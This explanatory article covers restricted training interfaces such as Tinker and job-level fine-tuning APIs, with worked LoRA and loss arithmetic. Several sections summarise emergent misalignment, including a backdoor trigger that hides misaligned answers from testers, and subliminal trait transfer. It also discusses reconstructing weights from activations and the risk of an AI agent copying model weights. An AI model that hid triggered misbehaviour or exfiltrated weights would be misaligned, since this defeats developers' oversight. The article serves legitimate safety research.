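# Restricted training interfaces for researchers, from fine-tuning APIs to Tinker

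## What is a restricted training interface?

A restricted training interface is a service that lets researchers train a language model without giving them the model's weights. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine the model's output for any input. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, change it or pass it on. With these interfaces, the weights stay on the provider's machines (the server), and the researcher's program (the client) sends data and instructions over a network and gets results back.

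Researchers use such services mainly for fine-tuning, which means training an already capable model, called the base model, a little further on new examples or toward a new goal. The older kind of service is the job-level fine-tuning API (an API is a set of commands that one program offers to another). The researcher uploads a dataset, picks a few settings and later gets a finished model, without seeing the training loop. On 1 October 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched a lower-level service called Tinker, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025). Tinker offers the individual operations of training, called training primitives, as remote calls, and the researcher writes the loop that combines them. This is more flexible than a job-level API, which suits someone who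 wants exactly the algorithm the provider wrote, because primitives are enough to build most of the training algorithms in common use, according to *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had early access to Tinker.

### One step of training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Llama 3, a family of models whose weights Meta has published, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so it computes 128,000 logits at each position. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The whole computation, from tokens to probabilities, is called the forward pass.

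Suppose the training text continues "The kettle is" with "boiling". Then "boiling" is the target token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.25, its logprob (the natural logarithm of that probability) is about −1.39. Training needs a single number to push down, the loss, and in ordinary supervised training the loss is the sum of the target tokens' logprobs with the sign flipped:

L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

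Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the desired answer. In the kettle example the loss is 1.39, and a perfect prediction would reduce it to zero.

The backward pass computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It starts at the logits, where each token's derivative is its probability, minus one if the token is the target. So "boiling" gets 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, which means that raising its logit lowers the loss, and every other token gets a small positive number. The backward pass then works back through the layers, using the chain rule to compute a derivative for each weight. The gradient is the list of these weight derivatives.

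Finally, the optimizer updates the weights. The simplest rule subtracts the gradient times a small constant, called the learning rate, from the weights. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to set the size of each change. If the update raises the probability of "boiling" to 0.30, the loss on this example drops to 1.20. A training run repeats this process on new text, often thousands of times.

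Only the forward pass, the backward pass and the update require the weights. A researcher can choose the text, mark the target tokens, write the loss formula and decide when to update without them, because the usual loss formulas need only logprobs from the model. The same division works for reinforcement learning, in which the model's own outputs earn a reward, because the client can compute the reward from the sampled text. Tinker divides the step this way. Thinking Machines' overview page, *Tinker*, explains that the researcher's script can run on an ordinary computer without a GPU (the specialised processor that training needs). The company's machines do the work that requires the weights.

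### LoRA and the size of an adapter

Updating all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory, and it leaves each user with a full-sized private copy. Tinker avoids both costs with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each such matrix W frozen and adds a correction to it:

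W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W turns k inputs into d outputs, then B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix. The rank r is small. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives 32 as Tinker's default. Training changes only A and B, which together form the LoRA adapter. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing it by r reduces the retuning needed when a researcher changes the rank.

B starts at zero and A starts with random numbers, so the product BA is zero at first and the model with a new adapter behaves exactly like the base model. If both started at zero, neither matrix would ever change, because the gradient for B contains A as a factor and the gradient for A contains B.

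The forward pass still multiplies by W, and the backward pass sends derivatives through W to reach the adapters in earlier layers. A client that held only A and B could not train them or run the model, because the adapter file contains no base weights.

An adapter for one matrix holds r × (d + k) numbers, while W itself holds d × k. The size of a whole adapter relative to its model depends on the model's dimensions. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 80 layers, a model width of 8,192, a feed-forward width of 28,672 and 8 key-value heads. Each head is 128 numbers wide, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026), so the key and value matrices each have 8 × 128 = 1,024 outputs. Each layer has four attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, and three feed-forward matrices, which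 process each position separately. At rank 32, the adapter's size is calculated as follows.

| Matrix | Inputs → outputs | Numbers in the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 8,192 → 8,192 | 524,288 |
| Key | 8,192 → 1,024 | 294,912 |
| Value | 8,192 → 1,024 | 294,912 |
| Attention output | 8,192 → 8,192 | 524,288 |
| Feed-forward gate | 8,192 → 28,672 | 1,179,648 |
| Feed-forward up | 8,192 → 28,672 | 1,179,648 |
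| Feed-forward down | 28,672 → 8,192 | 1,179,648 |
| One layer | | 5,177,344 |
| All 80 layers | | 414,187,520 |

So the adapter has about 0.41 billion numbers. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, it takes up 0.83 GB, roughly 1/170 of the base model's size of about 140 GB.

LoRA saves working memory too, though by a much smaller factor, because the server still has to hold the frozen base model. Training with Adam requires storing three numbers for each trained weight (the weight and its two running averages), and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that under LoRA this applies only to the adapter. Before counting gradients, full fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model would require storing about 210 billion numbers. LoRA would require roughly a third as many, the frozen 70 billion plus about 1.2 billion for the adapter.

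These figures depend on the researcher's or provider's choices. Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices of GPT-3, at rank 4, and got a checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained adapter) of about 35 MB for a 350 GB model. A restricted training interface does not have to use LoRA. A server could train the full weights without releasing them, though Redwood Research notes that it would then lose the efficiency of processing several users' requests together.

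### A ladder of access

Training primitives give more access than a chat window and less than a downloaded model, and researchers have proposed several scales for that range. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts access by activity: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having background information such as the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the security field's terms, from black-box access (inputs and outputs only) to white-box access (everything). It adds "de facto white-box" access, in which a user can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. A restricted training interface has a similar aim, but it runs only the operations its designers chose to offer.

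The access scales disagree on where fine-tuning belongs. Casper and colleagues exclude it from grey-box access, their middle category. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow grey-box users to fine-tune on their own data but reserve fine-tuning with a custom loss for white-box access. Under their scheme, a service like Tinker gives users a white-box capability but withholds the model's internal activations, some of which they class as grey-box. There is no standard set of access tiers yet, though the British defence think tank RUSI has called for one in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. For questions of secrecy, it is most useful to compare what the user can do with what leaves the server.

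| Rung | What the user can do | What leaves the server |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | Send prompts and read the replies | Text, sometimes with logprobs |
| Job-level fine-tuning | Upload a dataset, choose a few settings, then sample from the finished model | Progress figures such as the loss, and text from the finished model |
| Training primitives | Write the training loop: choose each batch of data, the loss and the moment of each update, and sample along the way | Logprobs of target tokens, text and, on some services, the trained adapter |
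| Remote access to activations | Run code that reads or changes values inside the model while it computes | Whatever internal values the user's code asks to keep |
| Full weights | Anything, on the user's own machines | The whole model, about 140 GB in the Llama example |

OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the best-known job-level interface, is closing. OpenAI has restricted who can start fine-tuning jobs, and the last day for existing users to start them is 6 January 2027, according to an email to customers reproduced in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

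*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system that gives researchers remote access to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute on the way from input to output. The researcher writes ordinary code describing an experiment. NNsight, the client software, turns the code into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, the server, which inserts those operations into the model's forward pass and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. In one example, a few lines of code switch on three neurons in a small Llama model, making it complete a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". Tinker's primitives have no equivalent of this. NNsight can also compute gradients and run training loops, so its users keep much of what the rung below offers.

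Activations rank just below full weights because they can reveal the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that sharing the product of weights and incoming activations may allow someone to reconstruct the parameters. If y = Wx, and a user can see both x and y for 8,192 linearly independent inputs, they can solve a system of linear equations to recover an 8,192-wide matrix W exactly (up to rounding), even if the weight file never leaves the server. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the more general point that stronger access brings a user closer to being able to reproduce the system. How much each form of access helps someone steal a model is less clear, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as an open question.

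### Convenience and protection

A provider might stop short of handing over weights for two quite different reasons.

One reason to offer a model through a restricted interface is convenience. Tinker's base models are public. *One Year of Tinker* (Thinking Machines, 2026) says the service launched with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families and has since added more than 20 others. Even the company's own model, Inkling, is free to download, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company recalls that its first customers wanted to avoid the cost and trouble of running their own GPUs. NDIF exists for much the same reason. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that running a 530-billion-parameter model takes a terabyte of GPU memory spread over several machines. They also surveyed interpretability papers and found that most of those from after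 February 2023 still studied small, weak models. In both cases, users could in principle do the server's job on their own hardware, and they would gain nothing by copying the base model through the interface.

The other reason is to keep the model's weights secret. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described the general idea: a developer can let people use a model through a cloud service without giving them a copy of it. Shevlane wanted developers to be able to control harmful uses, which they cannot do once users can alter or rebuild the model. He allowed for modifications that the developer authorises and carries out without giving users direct access to the model, and fine-tuning through an API is one example.

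Redwood Research applied this idea to AI developers' own staff. Its informed guess was that 90 percent of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading AI companies do so with scripts on machines that can read the weights, so a malicious employee, or an AI agent doing the same work, could save a copy. Working through an interface like Tinker would remove that ability while leaving most of the research possible. Redwood disclosed that Thinking Machines had given it early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports and the use of its name in the launch announcement. The argument does not depend on the 90 percent figure or on this arrangement. Thinking Machines describes Tinker as the same kind of API that leading laboratories already use internally. That may well be right, but a laboratory can run such an API for convenience and still leave its researchers other ways to reach the weights.

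The distinction matters because the two purposes call for different designs. If the base model is public, the provider has good reason to return whatever users find helpful, and Tinker lets them download their trained adapters and run them elsewhere. If the base model is secret, the adapter is useless outside the server, and an attacker can collect and study every value the interface returns. Tinker and NDIF, the services with the most flexible access, were both built around models that anyone can download. Their record is good evidence about what researchers can do without holding the weights, but much weaker evidence about whether a secret model would stay secret, because nobody has had a reason to try to steal the models they serve.

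## What research has been done through job-level fine-tuning APIs?

Tinker and NDIF serve open-weight models, which anyone can download, but job-level fine-tuning APIs have let outsiders train models whose weights are private for more than three years. OpenAI opened self-service fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in August 2023. Researchers have since used OpenAI's API in two widely discussed studies of how language models pick up bad behaviour, one on emergent misalignment and one on subliminal learning. Both studies also needed open-weight models for work that the API did not allow.

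### What a job takes in and gives back

A supervised job starts with a file of example conversations, each ending in the reply that the model should learn to give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The user then chooses a base model and a training method. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* lists only a few settings. For supervised training, the user can set the number of epochs (passes through the dataset), the batch size (examples per update) and a multiplier on the learning rate, or leave all three to OpenAI. The user can also add a validation file, which is used to measure progress on examples outside the training data, and a seed, which fixes the job's random choices.

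The user gets back a record of the job, a file of metrics and the name of a new model to send prompts to. In one of OpenAI's examples, a job on GPT-4.1 nano processes 1,700 tokens in about 15 minutes.

Supervised training works well when someone can write down the right answer. For cases where people can only tell a better reply from a worse one, OpenAI added direct preference optimization (DPO) in December 2024. Each example is a prompt with two replies, one preferred and one rejected. Google takes the same kind of data, as Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains. In its published form, DPO minimises this loss for each pair:

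L = − log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At first π and π₀ are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. A larger β gives more weight to staying close to the starting model. The user supplies the pairs and may set β, but cannot change the formula.

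In 2025 OpenAI extended self-service training to reinforcement learning. The user uploads prompts and a grader, which is a rule for scoring replies. The service samples several replies to each prompt, scores them with the grader and updates the model to make high-scoring replies more likely, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. A grader can compare strings, measure the similarity of two texts, run a Python script, ask another model for a score or combine several of these. In OpenAI's example, the model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half the reward depends on choosing the right verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and half is another model's score for the explanation. The model must already solve the task some of the time, because otherwise no reply earns a higher score than the others.

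Each new method gave users more say over what the model learns. OpenAI still runs the training loop and the grader, so users have to upload their grading code.

### Who can still train a closed model

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. It stopped accepting jobs from organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it also shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The last day for starting jobs is 6 January 2027. Finished models will keep working only as long as their base models do, which for GPT-4o and most of the GPT-4.1 family is until 14 January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning worked only on o4-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions.

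Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, is keeping them trainable for longer. Under a June 2026 schedule, existing customers can train GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and run the resulting models until October 2027. For everyone else, training was due to end when the base models retired in October 2026. These dates can change, and *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), an earlier announcement by a Microsoft employee, guaranteed GPT-4o training only until the end of September 2026. Microsoft also has reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 in private preview, according to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning*.

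Google is still making new models available for fine-tuning. Its developer-oriented Gemini API lost its last trainable model in May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, but fine-tuning continued on its cloud platform. Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available there on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Users can also train Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite with their own reward functions, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. These are Google's faster, cheaper models. Google did not announce fine-tuning for the more capable Gemini 4 Neon when it released that model two days before the 3.8 Flash announcement.

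In 2024 Anthropic began offering fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, its smallest model at the time, through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock.

An outside researcher starting today can train a closed Google model but can no longer sign up to train an OpenAI one. Both studies below relied mainly on OpenAI's API.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. The data contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. After one epoch of training through OpenAI's API, the researchers asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

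Another copy of GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether it is compatible with human interests) and for coherence. The researchers discarded incoherent answers and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent, which is probably a fairer measure of how widely the behaviour spread.

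The API suited the control experiments because each one needed only a different training file. Training on secure code produced no misalignment. Training on the same insecure code produced little or none when the user's request gave a harmless reason for it, such as a class on computer security. This suggests that the model learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself. In another experiment, the assistant in the training data wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and looked normal otherwise, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have missed the problem.

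The researchers repeated the main experiment on open-weight models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family, to test whether the effect was specific to OpenAI's models. The open-weight models showed it too, but less often. Among them, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct behaved most like GPT-4o.

They also used this Qwen model to study when the misalignment arises during training. They could not do this through the API, because OpenAI saves one checkpoint per epoch, so a one-epoch job produces only the finished model. They trained Qwen on machines they controlled, so they could save checkpoints throughout the run and compare training on insecure code with training on secure code.

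### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data. They told GPT-4.1 nano in its instructions that it loved owls, then had this "teacher" continue lists of random numbers. They kept only replies that consisted entirely of numbers in the permitted format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on 10,000 of these for ten epochs. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training.

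In a more worrying version, the researchers made the teacher misaligned by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code. They also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers.

The researchers passed data between different models, including the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, and found that the trait generally carried over only when teacher and student had the same base model. This counts against the obvious explanation, that some faint meaning survived the filter, because such meaning should affect any model that trains on the numbers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception and could influence each other. The researchers learned from an OpenAI employee that these two models had started training from the same initial weights. Without that information,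 which an ordinary API user has no way to find out, the exception would have looked like evidence against the researchers' explanation that the effect depends on shared initial weights.

That explanation has a mathematical basis, which is easiest to see in a simplified case. Let θ₀ be the starting weights that teacher and student share, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + δ, where δ is small. Write J for the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one gradient step, with learning rate η, to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

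Δθ = η JᵀJδ

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

δ · Δθ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student had started from different weights, its outputs would differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to δ, and the argument would fail. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. It covers only a single small step, so experiments are still needed to show how large the effect is after ten epochs on sampled text.

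Because the API offers no control over a model's initial weights, the researchers ran a direct test on small networks built to recognise handwritten digits. They gave each network a few extra outputs with no meaning and trained the student only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. When the student shared the teacher's initial weights, it then classified more than half of real digits correctly, although it had never trained on a digit or a label. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in small networks. The owl experiments fit the same explanation but cannot isolate it as cleanly.

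### From the behaviour to its cause

Neither study explained what had changed inside the closed models. Researchers soon looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in model activations, which no job-level API returns.

OpenAI's own staff could examine GPT-4o directly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler features, to compare the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They found a "toxic persona" feature that is normally active on text about or by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. These results are much better evidence that the feature causes misalignment than a correlation would be.

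Outside researchers turned to open models. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations of one misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B. Removing that direction from other versions fine-tuned on different data made them much less misaligned, so the different datasets seem to have produced a similar internal change.

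More recently, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on the evaluation questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, to predict its alignment scores afterwards. They also found that training shifted activations in similar ways on the training prompts and the evaluation questions, which may help explain why narrow training has broader effects. In a separate experiment, they varied the learning-rate schedule to look for a run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned, but found no strong example. OpenAI's API would not have permitted that experiment either, since its users set one learning-rate multiplier for the whole job.

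The API work was valuable in its own right because the effect was strongest in GPT-4o. A group that had tried only the small open models of the time might have dismissed it as noise. But explaining the effect required access to model weights.

### Reproducing a run with a hidden training loop

A scientist who wants to repeat a fine-tuning experiment needs several details of the original run that job-level APIs don't provide.

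The most basic detail that providers leave undisclosed is the exact loss. A supervised job presumably minimises the sum of negative logprobs, but the provider could average over tokens or examples, or add a penalty for moving away from the base model. The learning rate is also unclear, because users set a multiplier without knowing the value it multiplies. Microsoft discloses that it fine-tunes models with LoRA, but OpenAI's API has no setting for the rank. For reinforcement learning, users can set a "compute multiplier" that controls how much the model explores, but they don't know how the service uses the extra compute. These gaps make comparisons between closed and open models hard to interpret. For example, GPT-4o may have become more misaligned than Qwen because of its size, its earlier training or a different fine-tuning recipe, and the published results cannot separate these explanations.

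Users also cannot see which examples went into each update. At a batch size of 4, one pass through 6,000 examples takes 1,500 updates, and users cannot link a change in behaviour to the data that came just before it or test whether a different order would have prevented it. Reusing a seed should give the same result, although OpenAI warns that results "may differ in rare cases". The seed also doesn't help anyone reproduce the order on an open model. Researchers can train several copies with different seeds and report how much they vary, but this doesn't explain why they vary.

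Intermediate checkpoints are scarce, and the provider decides which ones to keep. For supervised jobs, OpenAI keeps only those from the last three epochs, so a ten-epoch run like the owl experiment loses the first seven. For reinforcement jobs, OpenAI keeps the three with the highest validation reward. This suits a customer who wants the best model, but it gives a biased sample to a researcher studying how models learn to cheat a grader, because successful cheating also raises the reward. Google keeps more checkpoints. A job of more than 10 epochs yields around 10 evenly spaced ones, according to Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning*.

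One partial workaround is to pause one of OpenAI's reinforcement jobs, which saves a checkpoint at that point. Another is to split a supervised dataset into pieces and run a chain of jobs, each starting from the last one's model, which also gives users rough control over the order of the data. But a chain of jobs may not match one long job, because each new job may reset the optimizer's running averages.

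Safety screening affects which experiments researchers can run. Before a reinforcement fine-tuning job starts, OpenAI runs the training data through an automated filter. Afterwards it tests the finished model in 13 categories, including harassment, violence and illicit advice, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. The user learns which categories failed, but OpenAI's guide does not give the pass thresholds. These checks are sensible for a commercial service but awkward for alignment research, because they should catch models that have become broadly misaligned. If OpenAI tightened the tests, a replication could fail for that reason alone, and published studies would over-represent the harmful behaviours that still pass.

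Finally, the service can change without the user knowing. A dated model name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, identifies the base model, but OpenAI's job record does not identify the version of the training software. If a second group repeats a job a year later and gets a different result, it cannot tell whether the original finding was fragile or OpenAI had changed its default settings, optimizer or filters.

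Providers give notice before they retire a model, but retirement ends replication on that model. GPT-4.1 nano, the model in the owl experiment, was listed for shutdown in October 2026. When OpenAI retires GPT-4o in January 2027, the misaligned versions that Betley and colleagues trained and the GPT-4o judge that graded their answers will also become unavailable. Microsoft's existing customers can retrain GPT-4o for a few months longer. After that, other researchers will still have the published datasets and the open-weight models, on which the effect was weaker.

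## How does Tinker work, call by call?

With Tinker, researchers write the training loop that OpenAI hides inside its fine-tuning service. In a program that runs on an ordinary computer, they choose the examples for each update, set the learning rate and decide when to save a checkpoint. They also specify the dataset, the loss function and, in reinforcement learning, the environment in which the model acts. Thinking Machines runs the GPUs, deals with hardware failures and stores the checkpoints.

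The program communicates with the server through a Python library. Version 0.39.0 came out on 7 November 2026, according to the release history of Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Python SDK* (2025). In the documentation from that week, a supervised run uses these calls.

| Call | What the client sends | What the server does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| `create_lora_training_client` | Name of the base model, rank, choice of layers, optimizer | Creates a new adapter and assigns machines to it | A training client, the object that carries the later training calls |
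| `forward_backward` | A batch of examples and the name of a loss | Runs both passes and adds up the gradients | Logprobs of the target tokens, and metrics |
| `optim_step` | Learning rate and other optimizer settings | Updates the adapter | Metrics |
| `save_state` | A name and, optionally, an expiry time | Stores the adapter and the optimizer's state | A path to the checkpoint |
| `save_weights_for_sampler` | A name and, optionally, an expiry time | Stores the adapter alone | A path to the checkpoint |
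| `sample` | A prompt, the number of replies wanted and sampling settings | Generates the replies | Tokens, their logprobs and the reason each reply stopped |

### Setting up a run

The program first creates a service client, which opens a session with the server, and then calls `create_lora_training_client`. Thinking Machines Lab's *ServiceClient* reference lists a default rank of 32, with adapters on the attention, feed-forward and unembedding layers. The unembedding layer is the model's last matrix, which turns its final activations into logits. The user can switch off the adapters for any of these three groups of layers.

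Some of Tinker's larger models are mixture-of-experts models, whose feed-forward layers contain many separate networks called experts. Each token passes through only a few of them. The feed-forward switch also applies to the experts, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *API Reference*.

Adapting the unembedding layer adds few trainable parameters. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this layer has 8,192 inputs and about 128,000 outputs, so a rank-32 adapter for it has 32 × (8,192 + 128,000) ≈ 4.4 million parameters. That is about 1 percent of the 414 million in the adapters for the attention and feed-forward layers.

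The user can also set a seed, which fixes the random numbers in the new adapter, so two runs can start from identical adapters or deliberately different ones. This gives the user some of the control over initial weights that Cloud and colleagues lacked in their subliminal-learning experiments, although the developer still chooses the base model's own starting weights.

### Turning text into a datum

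The training calls take tokens, so the client must convert text into token numbers before sending it. The library supplies each model's tokenizer, the program that does this conversion.

A training example, called a datum, has two parts. One is the sequence of input tokens. The other is a set of arrays that the loss function needs, which for ordinary supervised training are a target token and a weight for every position. If each word of "The kettle is boiling" were one token, the datum would look like this:

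| Position | Input token | Target token | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | kettle | 0 |
| 2 | kettle | is | 0 |
| 3 | is | boiling | 1 |

The targets are the input shifted by one place, because the model predicts the next token at each position. The weights restrict training to the part that the model should learn to write. With wₜ for the weight at position t, the loss is

L = − Σₜ wₜ log P(yₜ | x₁ … xₜ)

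Here only "boiling" counts. The weights are decimal numbers, so a researcher can also make some tokens count for less than others.

Chat data needs one more conversion. Every family of chat models has its own template, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Client software called a renderer applies the template and sets the weights. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 102*, for instance, the renderer gives weight only to the assistant's last message.

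The dataset stays on the researcher's computer, but every batch is sent over the network. Anyone training on sensitive text has to rely on the company's guarantee that it never trains on customers' content.

### Computing gradients

The client sends a batch of datums to `forward_backward` along with the name of a loss, such as "cross_entropy" for the formula above. Researchers can use their own loss with `forward_backward_custom`. The server runs the forward and backward passes and adds the gradients to any it has already stored for that adapter.

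For each datum, the server returns the logprob of every target token, including those with a weight of zero. The client can multiply these logprobs by the weights to get the loss, as Tutorial 102 does.

Thinking Machines Lab's documentation is inconsistent about whether the gradients come back as well. The *TrainingClient* reference and the one-line summary in *tinker.types* both list them in the result. But the full description, in *tinker.types.ForwardBackwardOutput*, has no field for gradients, only for the loss outputs, a label for their type, and metrics. The gradients almost certainly stay on the server. Returning them would also be slow, because a gradient has as many numbers as the adapter. In the Llama example, the client would download about 0.83 GB at every step.

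For mixture-of-experts models, the metrics describe how evenly tokens are spread across the experts. One is the fraction of experts that received any tokens. Another measures how far the busiest expert's load exceeds an equal share, as a multiple of that share, so a value of 2 means the expert received three times an equal share. If the fraction falls or the excess rises during training, the model may be starting to underuse most of its experts.

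A related call, `forward`, computes the loss without gradients. Researchers can use it to measure progress on examples kept out of training.

### Updating the adapter

`optim_step` applies the stored gradients. The default optimizer is AdamW, a version of Adam. For each number θ in the adapter, with gradient g, it makes this update:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η [ m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λθ ]

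Here m and v are the running averages of the gradient and of its square. Both start at zero, and m̂ and v̂ are the averages corrected for that starting value. The client sends the learning rate η, the constants β₁, β₂ and ε, and the weight decay λ, which pulls the weights being trained towards zero. Tinker sets λ to zero by default. The client can also cap the overall size of the gradient.

On the first step, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so the fraction is very close to +1 or −1 and almost every number with a gradient changes by η. At the tutorial's learning rate of 0.0002, each number in B changes by about 0.0002. The numbers in A do not change yet because B is still zero.

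The client sends these settings with every call, so it can change the learning rate at each step. Researchers could therefore use Tinker to run an experiment on learning-rate schedules, like the one Zhang and colleagues ran on emergent misalignment.

Because `forward_backward` and `optim_step` are separate calls, a researcher can also build a large batch out of small ones. If the loss is a sum over tokens, two `forward_backward` calls with 64 examples each produce the same total gradient as one call with all 128, and a single `optim_step` then applies it.

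### A complete run

Tutorial 102 puts these calls into a short loop. It trains Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, at rank 16 to play an assistant called "Tinker Tinker". The training data is eight short conversations, and the loop sends all eight to the server 15 times.

The average loss per token fell from 2.43 to 0.0009, which means the geometric mean of the probability the model gave to the correct token rose from about 9 percent to 99.9 percent. When asked who it was, the trained model repeated its training answer word for word. When asked how to save a checkpoint, a question that was not in the training data, it invented functions. The model had memorised eight answers and learned little about Tinker, as should be expected after 15 passes over eight examples.

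The tutorial then runs the same loop on Kimi K2.6, a far larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It changes the model's name and the renderer, raises the learning rate and runs fewer steps. Each step took about 7.5 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the small model, though the first step took longer in both cases.

### Saving and sampling

Tinker has two kinds of checkpoint. `save_state` stores the adapter with the optimizer's state, so that training can resume. `save_weights_for_sampler` stores only the adapter, for generating text. The server rejects any attempt to sample from a training checkpoint, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Data Model & Permissions*. With AdamW, a training checkpoint holds about three times as many numbers as a sampling checkpoint, because it also includes the optimizer's two running averages for each adapter weight.

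Both calls return a path beginning with "tinker://", and the files stay on the server until they expire or the user deletes them. A later program can pass the path of a training checkpoint to the server and resume training with the optimizer's averages intact. OpenAI does not guarantee that these averages carry over from one job to the next when a user chains jobs.

The client controls when checkpoints are saved, so a researcher who wants to see when misalignment appears during training can keep one after every tenth update, or after every update. Betley and colleagues had to move to an open-weight model on their own machines to do this. Storage is now the main limit. A free plan covers 100 checkpoints or 100 GB per organisation, whichever comes first, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *What's new*.

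To generate text, the program creates a sampling client from a saved adapter or directly from a base model. By default the sampling client uses a fixed copy of the weights, so further training does not affect it. A researcher can keep one sampling client from before a run and another from after it, and put the same questions to both. (Reinforcement learning can use a different kind, which picks up new weights as training goes on.)

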